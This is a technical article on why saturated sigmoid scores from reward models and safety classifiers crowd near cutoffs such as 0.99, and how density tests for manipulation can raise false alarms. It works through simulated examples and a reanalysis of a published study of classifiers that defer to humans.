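# Saturated reward-model and safety-classifier scores near decision cutoffs

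## Squashed scores and tests for a jump at a cutoff

A reward model scores how good a language model's answer is, and a safety classifier estimates the chance that a prompt or an answer breaks a rule. Developers turn these scores into decisions by choosing a cutoff, the score at which the decision changes, for example from block to allow or from fail to pass. Many of these systems report their scores as probabilities between 0 and 1.

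A tall histogram bar just above a cutoff is poor evidence of optimisation at the cutoff, which here means any process that selects or alters outputs because of the side of the cutoff on which they fall. For example, a service releases an answer only when its classifier gives at least a 0.99 probability that the answer is safe. An auditor plots a histogram of a few thousand of these probabilities. The bars climb steeply toward the right, and the one just above 0.99 is much taller than the rest. Somebody may have tuned the answers to pass, perhaps by rewriting the near misses or by drawing new answers until one passed. But the function that produces the probabilities can produce the same shape when nobody has touched the answers.

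### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier with two labels computes a raw number z, which can be any size, and then squashes it with the sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), to get a probability p. The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), is the logarithm of the odds and converts p back to z. As p nears 1, equal steps up in the logit raise p by less and less.

| Logit | Probability | Gain in probability from one more unit of logit |
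|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.00006 |

This flattening is called saturation, and it also happens near 0. Saturation alone accounts for much of the auditor's tall bar. In a histogram with bars 0.01 wide, the bar from 0.98 to 0.99 covers logits from 3.9 to 4.6, while the last bar covers every logit above 4.6.

Classifiers with several labels use the softmax, which raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. With two outputs a and b, the first probability is e^a/(e^a+e^b). Dividing top and bottom by e^a gives 1/(1+e^(−(a−b))), which is the sigmoid of a−b. So the logit of a two-label classifier is the difference between its raw outputs.

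With three or more labels, people sometimes call the chosen label's raw output its logit, as machine-learning code often does. But the logit of the label's probability p is still ln p − ln(1−p), which equals the label's raw output minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(output) over all the other labels. Suppose the raw outputs are 5 for "safe" and 3 for each of two kinds of "unsafe". The softmax probability of "safe" is then 0.79, and its logit is 1.3. An analyst who put the raw 5 through a sigmoid would get 0.993, which is on the wrong side of the cutoff. Adding 10 to all three outputs would change none of the probabilities, which is another reason not to read a single raw output as a logit.

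### Why training pushes scores to the ends

Saturation would matter less if logits stayed near zero, but the usual training losses favor larger ones. If u is the logit of the correct label, the cross-entropy loss on an example is ln(1+e^(−u)). This falls from about 0.01 at u = 4.6 to about 0.0001 at u = 9.2 and never reaches zero. Reward models trained on pairs of answers commonly use the same formula, called log-sigmoid loss, where u is the margin between the reward of the preferred answer and the reward of the other.

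*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses this for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data for which some choice of weights puts every training example on its correct side. No finite set of weights minimises the loss on such data. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to zero, while the size of the weights and the logit of every training example go to infinity. After t steps the weights are roughly ln t times a fixed vector, and the logits of the training examples closest to the boundary also grow like ln t. The gap between their probability and 1 therefore shrinks like 1/t, so ten times as much training moves a probability of 0.99 to about 0.999. The gap shrinks faster for examples farther from the boundary. The same theorem holds for softmax classifiers with several labels, on almost all separable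 datasets.

The proof covers linear models and extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer late in the process. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and followed it from epoch 50 to epoch 4,000. Training error fell from 4% to zero and training loss from 0.1 to 0.00003, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.99997 for the right label. The last layer's weights doubled in size. On images held out of training, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. They attribute the higher loss to the larger weights, which also make the remaining mistakes more confident. Scores on new data therefore also crowd near the extremes, including some at the wrong extreme.

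The direction of the weights can depend on the training method. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the earlier result on that direction to large constant steps, while Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, settles on a different one. But the direction hardly matters for the crowding of scores, because multiplying a separating set of weights by a large constant lowers the loss without changing the classifier, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Logits stay smaller if training stops early, large weights are penalized, or no weights can separate the data, for instance because the labels contradict each other. The degree of saturation in a given classifier therefore has to be measured. The loss does not contain the value 0.99, however, and a developer can pick that cutoff years after the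 training run that crowded the scores around it.

### Testing for a jump

The auditor needs to distinguish a steep rise in the density of the scores from a jump. The density is the curve that a histogram approaches as the sample grows and the bars narrow. It has a jump at the cutoff if its limit from below differs from its limit from above, so it can rise very fast there without having a jump.

The standard test for a jump at a cutoff comes from economics. Economists often compare people just above a programme's eligibility line with people just below it, and the comparison can go wrong if people choose their side. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed checking for this by testing whether the density of the variable that determines eligibility jumps at the line. In one of his simulations, 50,000 workers face a training scheme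 open only to those who earn 14 or less. Some who would have earned a little more cut their hours to qualify, so the density of earnings, which is smooth without the scheme, jumps at 14. In real data, he found no sign of a jump in the winning margins of popular elections to the US House, but strong evidence of one in votes on the House floor, where members can trade support beforehand.

The null hypothesis of a density test is that the density's limits at the cutoff, f− from below and f+ from above, are equal. McCrary's version starts with a very fine histogram in which no bar straddles the cutoff. It then fits a separate straight line to the tops of the bars on each side, giving most weight to the bars nearest the cutoff. The height of each line at the cutoff estimates the limit on that side. The test statistic is the estimated ln f+ − ln f− divided by its standard error.

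The analyst has to choose the bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff the fitting should reach. A narrow bandwidth leaves few observations and a noisy estimate, while a wide one fits a simple curve to a stretch of density that bends, which moves the estimate at the cutoff away from the true height. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, measured the effect of bandwidth on a newer version of the test that needs no histogram. They drew samples of 1,000 from a smooth bell-shaped curve with no jump, put the cutoff on its shoulder, and tested at the 5% level, 2,000 times for each setting. The uncorrected test rejected in 5% of samples, as it should, when they used half the bandwidth that minimises the mean squared error of the estimate. It rejected in 21% with that full bandwidth and in 86% with one and a half times that bandwidth.

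Fitting a more flexible curve and adjusting the standard errors brought the false rejection rate back to about 5%. But when the density above the cutoff really was half the density below, the corrected test detected the jump in fewer than half of the samples. McCrary's own simulations found false rejection rates of only roughly 4% to 7% on a normal density and a mixture of two normals. The two results are compatible because the error depends on how sharply the density bends within the window. A density of saturated probabilities can bend very sharply near 1, so McCrary's lower error rates may not hold there.

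The equal-width bin comparison is a cruder check that needs no curve fitting. The analyst counts the scores in two intervals of the same width on either side of the cutoff and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, apply it to Turkish mayoral elections. Of the contests that an Islamic party won or lost by up to two percentage points, it lost 47 and won 53, a split well within chance. They note that there is often no clear guideline for choosing the width. Researchers who study publication bias call the same method the caliper test. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) explains that the test assumes the density is smooth across the window, which is most plausible when the window is very narrow, but very narrow windows hold few observations.

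This dilemma is severe for saturated scores. Suppose logits are spread evenly around a cutoff at a probability of 0.99, with no jump or slope. The probability interval from 0.985 to 0.99 covers 0.41 units of logit and the interval from 0.99 to 0.995 covers 0.70, so the upper interval holds 1.7 times as many scores. If the two intervals held 270 outputs between them, the expected split would be 170 above the cutoff and 100 below, and the coin-flip test would reject an even split with a p-value far below 0.001. Shrinking both intervals to a width of 0.001 reduces the ratio to 1.10, and it continues to fall toward 1 as the intervals narrow.

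Unlike a difference caused by a slope, a real jump does not disappear as the window narrows. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) compares political-science results just above and just below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and finds about three times as many above it at each of three window widths. Such a steady ratio is hard to explain with a slope.

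Even a genuine jump does not by itself identify its cause. In *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026) caution that a rejection does not establish the mechanism and should not automatically count as evidence of strategic behavior. They also construct a case in which a smooth distribution of several scores acquires a jump when the analyst reduces the scores to a single distance from the boundary. With classifier scores, resampling until an answer passes could create a jump, but so could a logging rule that discards some of the failures. A continuous density does not rule out manipulation either. McCrary describes teachers who move equal numbers of pupils across the cutoff in each direction, which leaves the density unchanged.

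### The same jump in probabilities and in logits

What saturation does to a density follows from the rule for changing variables. Write g(z) for the density of the logits and f(p) for the density of the probabilities. A small interval of logits holds the same scores as the matching interval of probabilities, so the density must go up wherever the sigmoid compresses the scale. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1−p), which gives

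f(p) = g(z)/(p(1−p)), with z = ln(p/(1−p)).

At p = 0.99 the divisor is 0.0099, and the density in probabilities is about 101 times the density in logits.

When the cutoff c is strictly between 0 and 1, the divisor tends to c(1−c) from both sides. Both limits of the density are therefore multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so f+/f− equals g+/g−. If the density of the logits drops by a third at the matching point, so does the density of the probabilities at c. A true jump at an interior cutoff therefore can't come from saturation, and it remains after switching to logits. The plain difference f+ − f−, which Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma use in their statistic, does change by that factor (101 in the example), but it is zero on one scale exactly when it is zero on the other. This argument requires scores fine enough to have a density. Rounding can produce what *A Guide to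 Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) calls mass points, which are single values shared by many outputs.

Squashing does change the slope of the density. Differentiating the formula shows that the relative slope of f at p is the relative slope of g plus 2p − 1, all divided by p(1−p). At a cutoff of 0.99, the added term is 0.98, so the density of the probabilities rises through the cutoff even when the density of the logits is falling, as long as it falls at a relative rate of less than 0.98 per unit of logit.

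If logits follow a normal curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, their density is already falling at the cutoff of 4.6. In a histogram of the corresponding probabilities with bars 0.01 wide, the last three bars still hold 5.4%, 8.6% and 29.7% of the scores, as in the auditor's histogram. In a histogram of the same scores in logits, with bars of equal width and an edge at 4.6, the two bars below the cutoff hold 9.2% and 8.6%, and the one above it holds 7.6%.

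*Z-Curve Plot* (2025), a paper on publication bias, makes a similar change of scale. It plots z-statistics instead of p-values because small p-values get "squished together". Without publication bias, the z-statistics should follow a smooth mixture of roughly normal curves, which makes a break at 1.96 easier to see. There is no comparable guarantee about the shape of a logit distribution. It can also bend near a cutoff, and a test on logits still needs a sensible bandwidth, but using logits removes the bend that the sigmoid adds.

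## Simulated scores with no optimisation at the cutoff

A simulated classifier can show how large a false alarm saturation causes, because nobody has tampered with its outputs. Suppose it draws 10,000 logits from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then applies the sigmoid to each. The figures for this example are original calculations from that distribution, not published results. The counts are expected values, and in a single sample, a count with an expected value of 345 would typically differ from it by about 18.

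### Where the squashed density peaks

With g for the density of the logits and f for the density of the probabilities, the slope formula described earlier is:

d ln f/dp = (g′(z)/g(z) + 2p − 1) / (p(1−p))

Here g′/g is the slope that the logits already had, and 2p − 1 is the slope that the sigmoid adds.

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², g′/g equals −z/σ², so the squashed density is level wherever z = σ²(2p − 1). One solution is z = 0, where p = 0.5. Any others are where the curve σ²(2p − 1), plotted against z, meets the line of slope 1 through the origin again. The curve has slope σ²/2 at the origin and flattens out at σ² as z increases, so it meets the line again only if σ²/2 is greater than 1, which requires a variance above 2. At or below 2, the probabilities form one hump around 0.5, and above 2 they form two peaks with a dip between them.

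With a variance of 9, the upper peak is at a logit of 8.998, or a probability of about 0.9999. The density there is about 12, compared with 0.53 at the bottom of the dip. Beyond the peak the density falls to zero, but only about 14 of the 10,000 scores lie there, so in any ordinary histogram the bars climb to the right-hand edge.

### Bin counts near the end and in the middle

If each score in the two equal-width bins were equally likely to fall in either one, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error equal to the square root of their total. The table applies this standard error to bins 0.01 wide at five cutoffs.

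| Cutoff | Rise in density per 0.01 of probability, from the slope formula | Expected count just below | Expected count just above | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 6% | 110 | 117 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 12% | 163 | 185 | 1.1 |
| 0.98 | 27% | 260 | 345 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 47% | 345 | 628 | 9.1 |

At a cutoff of 0.99, an auditor would find nearly twice as many scores above the cutoff as below it, a difference of 9 standard errors, even though nobody has selected any scores. At 0.90, the same classifier would give no cause for suspicion. Cutoffs near 0 have the same problem, but with the excess below the cutoff.

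With 100,000 scores, every difference in the last column would grow by a factor of about 3.2, so the cutoff of 0.95 would also fail the check, at 3.6 standard errors. Having more scores makes this kind of false alarm more likely unless the analyst narrows the bins.

Even with a cutoff near 1, the density rises there only if the logits are spread out. When the logits have mean 0, the slope formula gives a rising density at 0.99 only if their standard deviation is above about 2.2. For a less saturated classifier, with a standard deviation of 1, the density falls steeply through 0.99, and the same check would find too few scores above the cutoff.

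In their practical introduction, Cattaneo and colleagues recommend looking for treatment effects at artificial cutoffs, where treatment doesn't change. The same check is useful for bin counts. Someone who moved scores across 0.99 would have no reason to create an excess at 0.98 or 0.97, whereas saturation produces an excess at each that grows steadily toward 1. This pattern doesn't rule out selection at 0.99, but the excess there is evidence of selection only if saturation doesn't explain it.

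### The same comparison in logits

The logit of 0.99 is 4.595. With logit bins 0.2 wide, the bin just below this value holds about 87 scores and the bin just above holds about 78, a difference well within chance. The excess above the cutoff is gone, and the lower bin now holds slightly more scores because the normal curve is already falling there.

This result depends on bin width as well as the change of scale. The logit bins are much narrower than the original ones, covering probabilities from 0.9878 to 0.9918, while the original pair covered 0.98 to 1. Probability bins 0.002 wide, which hold about as many scores as the logit bins, give 79 below and 87 above, a difference that is also within chance. Logit bins a full unit wide, by contrast, hold 526 below and 317 above, a shortfall of 7 standard errors. At the cutoff, the density falls by 51% per unit of logit on the logit scale and rises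 by 47% per unit of logit on the probability scale, so it is flat on neither.

Switching to logits therefore doesn't fix a comparison of wide bins, but it does remove the open-ended last bin. A shortfall above the cutoff is also at least the opposite of what an auditor expects if somebody has pushed answers over it, though it could hide a modest amount of pushing.

### Density tests, bends and the edge at 1

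A density test can allow for the density's slope. In *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018) compute the share of scores at or below each value and fit a quadratic curve to these shares on each side of the cutoff. Each curve's slope at the cutoff estimates the density on that side. A quadratic curve corresponds to a density that follows a straight line, so the method can absorb a steady rise or fall that the bin comparison would count as a difference between the two sides. A bend in the density can still show up as a jump.

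In the logit example, the same windows are one unit wide and contain 526 and 317 scores. If the fit gives most weight to the scores nearest the cutoff, the expected estimate on each side is within about 1% of the true density, and the two errors nearly cancel. Sampling noise is much larger, about 12% on each side. The density test therefore avoids the bias that gives the bin comparison a false positive of 7 standard errors on these windows.

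At 0.99, the density curve bends about four times as much on the probability scale as on the logit scale, for windows that are equally wide in logits at the cutoff. Cattaneo and colleagues give a formula for the bandwidth that minimises the mean squared error of the density estimate. For the true curve in this example, the formula gives about 2 units on the logit scale and 0.0113 on the probability scale, which is more than the 0.01 between the cutoff and 1.

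If the window reaches the upper edge of the score range, it includes the density's full rise to its peak at 0.9999 and the sharp fall after it, which a straight line can't fit. The true density at 0.99 is 4.16 on both sides. With a bandwidth of 0.01, the expected estimates are about 4.1 from below and 3.5 from above, a false drop of 0.6. With a bandwidth of 0.2, they are about 2.4 from below and just under 3 from above, a false rise of 0.5.

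In a sample of 10,000, either error is at most about one standard error, so the test would usually find nothing. With 100,000 scores and the same bandwidths, the drop would average about 2.6 standard errors and the rise about 3. An analyst could then, depending on the bandwidth, report a significant shortage or excess above the cutoff from the same untouched scores.

These figures are for the test without bias correction. The correction described earlier should reduce the error, but it also lowers the test's power somewhat. A bandwidth that shrinks as the sample grows also helps, but the optimal one shrinks by only 37% when the number of scores grows tenfold. Cattaneo and colleagues' software chooses the bandwidth using simple rules of thumb for the unknown features of the density, and those rules may work poorly on a curve that bends as sharply as this one. An analyst who has to work with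 probabilities should at least check that the result holds at other bandwidths and that the upper window stops well short of 1.

In theory the test is sound here, because it requires a density that is positive and smooth near the cutoff, and the squashed normal curve is both at every cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. But Bugni and Canay (2018) point out in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* that for any given sample size, some smooth density is steep enough to be indistinguishable from one with a jump. One of their simulation designs illustrates this with a continuous density that drops from 0.75 to 0.25 over an interval as short as 0.1.

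Bugni and Canay's own test takes a fixed number of scores nearest to the cutoff and checks whether about half of them lie above it, without fitting a curve to them. The rule for choosing that number fits a normal curve to the data and gives a smaller number when the curve is low at the cutoff. In the example, it selects about 58 scores on the probability scale and 40 on the logit scale, before a final small adjustment. By their formula for the bias, the actual slope at the cutoff then shifts the result by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on either scale. Using so few scores reduces the test's power. With 58 scores, it needs about 37 on one side to reject at the 5% level, so it would usually miss anything but a large jump.

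The edge at 1 also distorts ordinary smoothed density plots. *lpdensity* (2019), the paper on a software package for the running-share method, explains that conventional kernel density estimates fail at and near the end of a variable's range. It offers the running-share method as a replacement that adapts to the edge.

A simple estimate of the density at each point is the share of scores within 0.01 of it, divided by 0.02. Above 0.99, part of that interval lies beyond 1, where there can be no scores. The estimate rises from 3.0 at a probability of 0.98 to 4.9 at 0.99, then falls to 4.1 at 0.995, even though the true density rises from 4.2 at 0.99 to 5.6 at 0.995. The plot therefore peaks exactly at the 0.99 cutoff, but only because the smoothing width happens to equal the distance from the cutoff to 1.

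### A cutoff in the middle

At a cutoff of 0.5, the slope formula gives zero, so saturation creates no false excess in this example, but it leaves few scores to test. Only about 533 of the 10,000 scores fall between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 1,590 if the logits had a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose an analyst compares the number of scores from 0.45 to 0.5 with the number from 0.5 to 0.55, testing at the 5% level. Optimisation at the cutoff would have to make the upper count about 1.27 times the lower one for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the less saturated sample, a ratio of about 1.15 would be enough. Finding no jump at 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence in the more saturated sample that nobody selected outputs at the cutoff.

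Converting the scores to logits doesn't add any near the cutoff, since the same 533 lie between −0.2 and 0.2. But it does justify a wider window, because the normal curve of the logits bends less at its centre than the curve of the probabilities does at the bottom of its dip. The bandwidth formula gives about 1.8 units on the logit scale, a window that holds some 4,400 scores, and about 0.27 on the probability scale, which holds some 3,100.

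Density tests need a lot of data. In one simulation by Cattaneo and colleagues, with 1,000 observations and a density above the cutoff that was 80% of the density below, the bias-corrected test detected the difference in only about 12% of samples. The result can also depend on how the test weights nearby scores. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) describes a dataset where the recommended procedure missed a fairly large jump because its confidence intervals were unexpectedly wide at the cutoff. Changing only the weighting function narrowed the intervals enough for the test to detect the jump.

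### Folding and clipping

Every feature described so far has come from the shape of a smooth curve. Two common ways of reporting scores produce real breaks in the distribution, and converting the reported scores to logits does not remove them.

The first is folding. Many systems report a label together with its probability, which for two labels is the larger of p and 1−p, so no reported score can be below 0.5. In the example, the density of the reported scores is zero just below 0.5 and 1.06 just above it. In logits, folding replaces z with its absolute value, so the density is zero just below 0 and 0.27 just above. Folding therefore guarantees a jump at 0.5, and a density test there would have no observations below 0.5.

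Folding also affects cutoffs elsewhere. Because the example is symmetric, the counts around 0.99 double to 689 and 1,256, and the difference grows from 9 to 13 standard errors. Half of those scores belong to outputs that the classifier confidently gave the other label, and if the decision depends on the probability of "safe", those outputs were far from its cutoff. Using the reported label to recover p for the same label throughout, before taking logits, fixes this.

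The second is clipping, where software replaces every score beyond a fixed bound with the bound itself, often to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Clipping at 0.999 moves about 107 of the 10,000 scores to exactly that value, creating a mass point, as rounding can. On the logit scale these scores all sit at 6.907, and the spike is if anything easier to see there, because a logit bin 0.2 wide just below it holds only about 20 scores.

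If scores are clipped at the cutoff, the result looks like extreme manipulation. Clipping at 0.99 puts 628 scores exactly on the cutoff and none above it. If the rule passes scores of at least 0.99, all 628 pass, whether expressed as probabilities or logits. Logits saved before clipping would show the smooth curve, but logits computed from the clipped probabilities cannot.

A bound well above the cutoff affects the tests less. Bugni and Canay's conditions allow mass points away from the cutoff, and their test is unaffected as long as the nearest scores it uses do not reach the spike at the bound. A test that fits a curve is also unaffected if its window does not reach the spike. With the cutoff at 0.99 and the bound at 0.999, the upper window has to stop below 0.999 (6.907 in logits).

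## Density tests on classifiers that defer to humans

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) ran density tests on scores from real rather than simulated classifiers, using five datasets and nine cutoffs for each. Nobody had selected or altered anything to pass those cutoffs, but the tests still rejected continuity at many of them.

A deferring system is a classifier that hands some inputs to a human expert. It gives each input a reject score, which should be higher when the human is more likely than the model to be right. The human answers if the score is at or above a cutoff, and the model answers otherwise. The cutoff depends on the target coverage, the share of inputs the model should handle. For a coverage of 0.70, the cutoff is the 70th percentile of the reject scores on a validation set, so the human gets roughly the 30% of new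 inputs with the highest scores.

Palomba and colleagues wanted to measure how much accuracy changes when the human answers instead of the model. An outside auditor may see the model's answers only for the inputs the model kept and the human's answers only for the rest. The auditor can still compare accuracy just above and just below the cutoff, if neither the human's accuracy nor the model's would change abruptly there. That condition can fail if someone can push scores across the cutoff, which the density test checks for.

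Nobody could have done so in these experiments, because the inputs were fixed sets of images, texts and simulated data, and the cutoffs came from the scores of models that had already finished training.

Setting a cutoff from the same scores being tested can cause a different problem. Fort, Ichino and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Cutoff RD Designs with Observations Located at Each Cutoff*, describe programmes that fill a fixed number of places in order of score, which leaves one applicant exactly on the cutoff. This problem doesn't arise here, because the percentile cutoff is computed on the validation set and the tests use other inputs.

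### Results on the five datasets

Palomba and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They compared seven deferral methods, but their density plots show only the most accurate one for each dataset. The test sizes below are calculated from the 20% share.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | In the test set | Method in the density plot | Coverages where the test rejects |
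|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| synth | Artificial data with two labels | 50,000 | 10,000 | Asymmetric SoftMax | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| cifar10h | Sort small photographs into ten categories | 10,000 | 2,000 | Compare Confidence | 0.10 |
| galaxyzoo | Decide whether a galaxy is smooth | 10,000 | 2,000 | Compare Confidence | Most of the nine |
| hatespeech | Find offensive or hateful language | 25,000 | 5,000 | Realizable Surrogate | None |
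| xray-airspace | Find airspace opacity in chest X-rays | 4,400 | 880 | Realizable Surrogate | 0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 |

Compare Confidence trains a second model to predict whether the human will be right, then compares that model's confidence with the classifier's. Asymmetric SoftMax and Realizable Surrogate train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The other four methods are Selective Prediction, Differentiable Triage, Cross-Entropy Surrogate and One-vs-All.

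Palomba and colleagues call the density test a permutation test, but they ran it with the default settings of the *rddensity* software package. The package's rdpackages web page describes tests based on local polynomial density estimates, which is the running-share method from the simulated example. The package also adjusts for repeated values (mass points), so they don't automatically invalidate its results.

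They attribute the galaxyzoo result to reject scores that peak around one value and vary little, so a small change in score goes with an abrupt change in accuracy. On synth the scores peak at −1 and 1. They see similar trends on cifar10h and xray-airspace.

The synth results only partly fit this explanation. High coverages put the cutoff among the highest scores, where a peak at 1 could cause trouble. The accuracy results also suggest that the inputs with scores in the top half differ little from one another. At every coverage from 0.50 to 0.90, the human is about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred inputs, as expected if all of these inputs came from the region where the labels are coin flips and the simulated human is right 90% of the time. But a peak at −1 should cause similar trouble at low coverages, and the test doesn't reject at any coverage below 0.70,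 perhaps because the lower peak is broader.

The rejections at 0.40 and 0.50 on xray-airspace do not necessarily contradict the explanation, even though those cutoffs are in the middle. Coverage is a rank, so if half of the scores crowd against one end of the range, the 40th percentile is at that end too.

### Chance and the placebo cutoffs

If every density were smooth and the test worked as intended, 45 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false rejections on average. There were at least five rejections on galaxyzoo and eight on the other datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. It could easily explain the single rejection on cifar10h, though, because nine independent tests would produce at least one false rejection 37% of the time.

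By the same calculation, three or more rejections out of nine, as on synth, would occur less than 1% of the time. That figure is too low because tests at neighbouring cutoffs share many of the same scores, so an accidental cluster of scores can cause several rejections in a row. Palomba and colleagues also used only one random split of each dataset, so their results can't show whether a rejection would recur with different test inputs.

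They also estimated the effect on accuracy at two placebo cutoffs, where answering doesn't switch between the classifier and a human. These were the 75th percentile of the scores below the real cutoff and the 25th percentile of the scores above it. For a coverage of 0.50, they are roughly the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of all the scores.

Cifar10h, hatespeech and xray-airspace showed no significant effects at the placebo cutoffs. Synth showed significant effects only at the higher placebo cutoff, for coverages of 0.80 and above. Galaxyzoo showed significant effects where there should have been none, and the paper advises taking the estimates at the real cutoffs "with a grain of salt".

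The researchers attribute the failures on galaxyzoo to the same peak in the scores. This is plausible, because a straight line fits a steep, curved stretch of accuracy as badly as it fits one of density. Crowded scores could also cause the same failure in another way. The description of the placebo test doesn't mention discarding inputs on the far side of the real cutoff. If the researchers kept them, crowding would put the real and placebo cutoffs very close together, and a window around the placebo cutoff could include the real change from model to human.

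The published accuracies give a rough check on the estimates at the real cutoffs. When coverage rises from 0.50 to 0.70 with Compare Confidence on galaxyzoo, the model takes over about 20% of the images and the system's accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points. The human must therefore be about 12 points less accurate than the model on those images. The estimate at the cutoff for 0.60 coverage is 23 points. The same calculation at coverages from 0.30 to 0.70 gives gaps of 9 to 16 points, while the estimates range from 17 to 23. Some difference is expected because the calculation averages over a band of images, but the estimates are larger at all five coverages.

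The nine cutoffs in the density tests are arbitrary percentiles, so they serve the same purpose as the artificial cutoffs in the simulated example. On galaxyzoo, most of these cutoffs produce rejections, which suggests that the cause is the shape of the score distribution rather than tampering.

### Many images with the same score

The galaxyzoo results for Selective Prediction, which is not the method shown in the density plot, also show signs of a large mass point. Selective Prediction defers the images on which the classifier is least confident, as measured by the largest softmax value. Its results barely change between coverages of 0.00 and 0.30. The effect of deferral is −0.097 at 0.00 and −0.096 at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, with the same p-value to three digits. The system's accuracy is 0.743 at all four coverages.

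The number of deferred images can be worked out from these figures. Deferral changes only the answers to deferred images, so

system accuracy − model accuracy = share deferred × effect of deferral.

The model alone has an accuracy of 0.839 with Selective Prediction and 0.843 with Compare Confidence. Palomba and colleagues do not report the values in the last two columns below, which are calculated from their published figures.

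| Coverage | Share that should be deferred | Selective Prediction: effect | Selective Prediction: accuracy | Selective Prediction: share deferred | Compare Confidence: share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.096 | 0.743 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.096 | 0.743 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.096 | 0.743 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.056 | 0.806 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.039 | 0.821 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

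At a coverage of 0.30, Selective Prediction should leave about 30% of the images to the model, but it seems to have deferred all of them, probably because many images share the lowest reject score. If the 30th percentile equals that score, every image is at or above the cutoff and goes to the human. At a coverage of 0.40, the cutoff is above that score, and the model keeps about 41% of the images. Between 30% and 41% of the 2,000 test images therefore probably have the lowest score.

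The lowest reject score belongs to the images the classifier is most confident about, so the shared value is probably a softmax output that the computer rounded to exactly 1. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't list the scores.

Unchanged accuracy alone would be weaker evidence. On xray-airspace, Selective Prediction also has the same accuracy, 0.877, at coverages of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. But there the effect of deferral rises from 0.034 to 0.043, which implies that the share deferred falls from about 85% to 67%. Accuracy stays the same because the human and the model do about equally well on the images the method stops deferring.

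The galaxyzoo results support the inference because they lack estimates of the effect at the cutoff for Selective Prediction at coverages from 0.10 to 0.40. An earlier version of the paper, *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024), attributes such gaps to scores that peak around a value and vary too little at the cutoff for the software to produce an estimate. If a large group of images tied at the lowest score, no images would fall below the first three cutoffs, and the images below the fourth would have few distinct scores for the software to fit a line to.

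However, this tie can't explain the density tests on galaxyzoo, which used Compare Confidence. That method deferred close to the intended share at each coverage in the table, and its results have no gaps. The same calculation gives no sign of a large tie for the methods that Palomba and colleagues tested on the other four datasets, but it wouldn't detect a small one. Because the accuracies are rounded to three decimals, it could easily miss a value shared by 20 to 40 of the 2,000 galaxy images.

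A steep or sharply bent density is therefore the better explanation for most of the galaxyzoo rejections, but ordinary saturation may not be enough to cause them. In the simulated example, the bend near 1 caused an error of at most about one standard error with 10,000 scores, and galaxyzoo has a fifth as many. Either galaxyzoo's scores crowd together much more sharply than the simulated ones, or small ties add to the problem. If nearly all the scores lie close to one value, the windows at several cutoffs could include the same tie.

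### What a test on logits would show

The paper reports no density tests on logits. Palomba and colleagues have released their code, so somebody could run these tests, and the three explanations predict different results. The table assumes that the analyst reselects the bandwidth after changing the scale.

| Explanation | Logits computed from the stored scores | Logits saved before squashing | Original scale, new random split |
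|---|---|---|---|
| Squashing makes the density steep or sharply bent | Most rejections disappear | Most rejections disappear | Rejections recur at similar coverages |
| Many scores share one value because of rounding | The tie remains, and is infinite if the shared value is 1 | The tie breaks up | Rejections recur near the shared value |
| Chance | Rejections mostly remain if the windows hold about the same scores | Same as for stored scores | Rejections move or disappear |

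Repeating the density test on logits does little to expose a chance rejection, because logits keep the scores in the same order. If slightly too many inputs happen to fall just above the cutoff, they remain just above it on the logit scale. Repeating the test on a new split is a better check.

Logits would be easy to compute for Selective Prediction on galaxyzoo, where the score is the larger of the two labels' softmax probabilities. But the reject scores on synth peak at −1 and 1, so they are not probabilities and ln(p/(1−p)) doesn't apply directly. An analyst could rescale a score s to run from 0 to 1 and then take the logit, which gives ln((1+s)/(1−s)). This would spread out the scores crowded near −1 and 1. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 would become 5.3 and 7.6.

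The same conversion might not help with galaxyzoo. Suppose that Compare Confidence scores each image by subtracting the classifier's confidence from the estimated probability that the human is right. When both are above 0.99, the score is within 0.01 of zero, so all of these images fall into 1% of the range from −1 to 1. The conversion doubles scores this close to zero, which leaves the shape of the resulting peak unchanged. The test could keep rejecting even though saturation caused the peak, because the saturation happened before the subtraction.

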